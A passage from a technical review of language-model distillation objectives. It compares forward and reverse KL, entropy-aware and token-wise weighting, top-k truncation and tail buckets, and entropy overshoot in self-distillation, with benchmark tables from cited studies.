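Later in training, 15 to 20 per cent of tokens pass this threshold. Jin and colleagues regard them as points where several lines of reasoning are possible, and argue that reverse KL gives an unstable signal there. They illustrate this with a teacher that chooses among 80 options and a student that samples only from its own ten most probable options. The student's top choice changed about 7 times during training when the teacher's distribution was sharply peaked and 84 times when it was flatter.

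Part of that instability comes from the set-up, in which the student's ten probabilities sum to one but a flat teacher typically gives those ten options only about half its probability. The average reward is then always negative, so the options the student rates most likely keep losing score until others replace them. A student that could use all 80 options would not have this problem.

Real models give better evidence that variety is lost. On AIME problems, 18.5 per cent of the tokens written by the teacher, Qwen3-8B, had an entropy of at least 1.0. The share was 6.8 per cent for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL alone. Adding forward KL brought the student's share much closer to the teacher's.

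The table shows averages over six sets of mathematics problems, with eight answers to each problem.

| Student | Accuracy, reverse KL only | Accuracy, forward KL added | Pass@8, reverse KL only | Pass@8, forward KL added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 19.8% | 20.9% | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 30.2% | 31.2% | 48.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 41.5% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 61.8% |

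Pass@8 rose more than accuracy, as we would expect if the students retained more lines of reasoning. But the tests are small, and more than half of the largest student's gain in pass@8 comes from solving six more problems, three in each of two tests.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether the choice of tokens mattered, using the 1.7-billion-parameter student on MATH500.

| Addition to reverse KL | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
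|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 84.8% |
| A bonus for entropy | 66.9% | 86.0% |
| Forward KL at a random 20% of tokens | 67.3% | 84.8% |
| Forward KL at every token | 67.6% | 86.2% |
| Forward KL where the teacher is unsure | 68.7% | 87.6% |

The entropy bonus kept the student's entropy about as high as the full method did, but left the student further from the teacher at uncertain tokens. Which tokens the student gives probability to therefore seems to matter, as well as how widely it spreads that probability.

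These differences could partly be due to chance. When the researchers varied the threshold from 0.6 to 1.6, accuracy ranged from 64.8 to 68.7 per cent with no clear trend, and three of the six thresholds did worse than reverse KL alone. They also chose the final threshold using the same tests they report results on.

### A separate balance for every token

*ToDi* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) sets the balance between forward and reverse KL separately for each token in the vocabulary. It builds on the contrast seen in the colour example, where forward KL does more to raise the narrow student's low probability for "grey" and reverse KL does more to lower the spread student's excess probability for "green". Forward KL gets a weight of p/(p + q) and reverse KL gets the rest, so forward KL gets 91 per cent of the weight for "grey" and 5 per cent for "green".

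Training holds these weights fixed while computing each update. Because the weights depend only on the ratio p/q, the update equals the gradient of another f-divergence, which infinitely penalizes both missing and surplus mass. If the student can match its teacher, the optimum is therefore still an exact match.

The table shows average Rouge-L, the measure of word overlap, on five sets of instructions.

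| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS | TV | ToDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120 million parameters | 18.1 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 18.7 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 24.0 | 24.1 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 24.8 |

ToDi's lead is small. JS scored lower than either direction of KL, so combining the two directions does not always give a result between them. Jin and colleagues ran ToDi on MATH500 and got an accuracy of 67.4 per cent and a pass@8 of 86.8 per cent, close to the results of their own method.

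### Computing the loss on the top tokens only

A full comparison can require 262,000 probabilities at each position, so developers often keep only the k most likely tokens. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists published methods with k between 10 and 128.

This shortcut can change the objective. Some methods renormalise, rescaling each model's probabilities for the kept tokens so that they sum to one. Others treat all the remaining probability, called the tail, as one extra token.

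A loss computed on renormalised probabilities doesn't measure how much probability the student gives to the tail. Suppose a developer keeps only "blue" and "grey" from the colour example and renormalises. A student that says "blue" 30.3 per cent of the time, "grey" 19.7 per cent and "green" 50 per cent has the same ratio of "blue" to "grey" as the demonstrator, so its renormalised loss is zero. Its full forward KL is 0.64, because it says "green" fifty times as often as the demonstrator does.

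Khanbayov and Kurban prove that when the teacher chooses the tokens, the renormalised loss has no gradient that could correct the tail's size. Training can still change that size as a side effect. Suppose a student gives two kept tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, leaving 0.1 in the tail, and the teacher prefers the second token. The loss lowers the first token's score and raises the second's by the same amount, say 0.1. The first token loses more probability than the second gains, so the tail grows from 10 to 10.7 per cent.

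In *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, Huang and Wei (2026) found that this growth can ruin a training run. They used reverse KL on the student's own text with the teacher's top 16 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Student and teacher | Sampled token only | Top 16, renormalised | Top 16 with a bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenThinker3-7B | 37.2% | 33.4% | 38.7% |
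| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.6% | 10.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-30B | 44.3% | 42.2% | 44.6% |

In the first pair, the renormalised student's entropy rose to about 6, while the entropy of the student trained with the bucket stayed below 1.5. Here, truncation made reverse KL broaden the student's distribution, which it normally narrows.

The damage was milder in Khanbayov and Kurban's off-policy runs. With k set to 256, a student ended with 7.8 per cent of its probability in the tail, compared with 4.7 per cent for full forward KL and 2.2 per cent for the teacher. Adding the ordinary next-token loss cut the difference to about a quarter. On-policy training may be more vulnerable because a student that samples from the tail must then continue from contexts where the teacher's predictions are uncertain.

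*Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a bucket fixes only the tail's total probability, not how the student divides it among tokens, and that the error this hides can be large even when the bucket is small. *ResOPD* (2026) shows that leaving out the tail without renormalising also gives the wrong gradient for reverse KL. SafeSteer's restriction to 50 refusal tokens leaves out the tail in this way.

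The effect on entropy also depends on who selects the tokens. Early in training in the toy model, Zucchet and Linderman found the same pattern as in self-distillation when the student selected them, and the reverse when the teacher did:

| Who selects the tokens | Renormalised | One bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Entropy hardly depends on k | Entropy rises as k falls |
| Teacher | Entropy rises as k falls | Entropy hardly depends on k |

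The result in the upper right cell probably occurs because the student's own list can omit tokens the teacher prefers. The teacher then assigns a large total probability to the bucket of omitted tokens, and the student can match that total by raising the probability of any tokens in the bucket.

The forward KL term in entropy-aware distillation avoids a growing tail because it rescales only the teacher's probabilities. The term is therefore lowest when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's 16 tokens.

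Developers can also avoid truncation by storing the vector the teacher computes its scores from, then rebuilding the full distribution during training. For Qwen3-8B, the vector takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 1,536 for the top 256 tokens and about 304,000 for the whole vocabulary.

### Entropy overshoot in self-distillation

Self-distillation with reverse KL can make the student's entropy collapse. In *E2-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite failure under forward KL and call it entropy overshoot. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student that was also given the solution. The student's entropy rose above the teacher's early in training and stayed above it.

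Liu and colleagues give two causes. The first is that the teacher is confident in its own reasoning but less so when it has to continue the student's, which makes its guidance hard to follow. The second is that forward KL keeps spreading the student's probability without pulling it back. This second claim is too strong, because forward KL does lower the score of any token the student overuses. But the entropy identity implies that a fully trained student's entropy stays above its teacher's by whatever divergence remains, and guidance the student can't follow keeps that divergence large.

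Their remedy uses forward KL at tokens where the student's entropy is at or below the teacher's, and reverse KL where it is above. Tokens with larger differences in entropy get more weight. The teacher also receives a similar solved problem instead of the solution to the current one.

For Qwen3-1.7B, standard self-distillation scored 44.6 per cent on four mathematics tests, almost the same as the untrained model's 44.5. Switching direction raised the score to 47.6, and the extra weighting raised it to 48.4. Changing what the teacher saw gave 46.0 on its own and 48.9 combined with the other two changes. For the other three models, the full method beat standard self-distillation by a smaller margin of 0.7 to 2.2 points.

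Switching also did better than a fixed, equal mix of the two directions, which reduced both extremes but applied both corrections regardless of the student's state. An adaptation of entropy-aware distillation scored only 44.3. It uses only the teacher's entropy, so it can't detect when the student has become too spread out.

Comparing entropies can also miss differences between the teacher and the student. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the student gives them 0.4 and 0.6, their entropies are equal and the student gets no correction. This seems rare in practice, since the two distributions overlapped by 98.5 per cent on average at the positions with the least weight.

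### What a mixture can and cannot fix

Mixing the two directions can change how a student divides its probability among the outputs it can produce. This may only trade one problem for another, as in OPSA, where an equal mix reduced over-refusal but allowed more harmful responses.

A combined objective can't supply missing knowledge, so on a question with four equally likely answers, only a quarter of the student's guesses are right at any mixing weight λ. Changing the teacher's information can help more. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports an experiment that varied what a stronger teacher saw. Students scored 59.5 on a Chinese exam benchmark when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra and 71.3 when it saw hints about the steps.

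A mixture also cannot make up for actions the student cannot perform. A fixed-weight sum of f-divergences is an f-divergence, and so are generalised JS and, in effect, ToDi. Therefore, none of them will rank always stacking slowly above always failing for the block-stacking robot.

Even forward KL can preserve only the variety present in the demonstrations, so narrow demonstrations are still a problem. The same review describes self-distillation in which the teacher was given one of the student's own correct solutions, chosen at random. Common solutions came up most often, so training reinforced them. Pass@1 rose from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, while pass@16 fell from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. This student had higher token entropy than one trained with GRPO but less variety in its solutions, so a developer who tuned a mixture of the two directions to keep entropy high could have missed the loss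 of variety.
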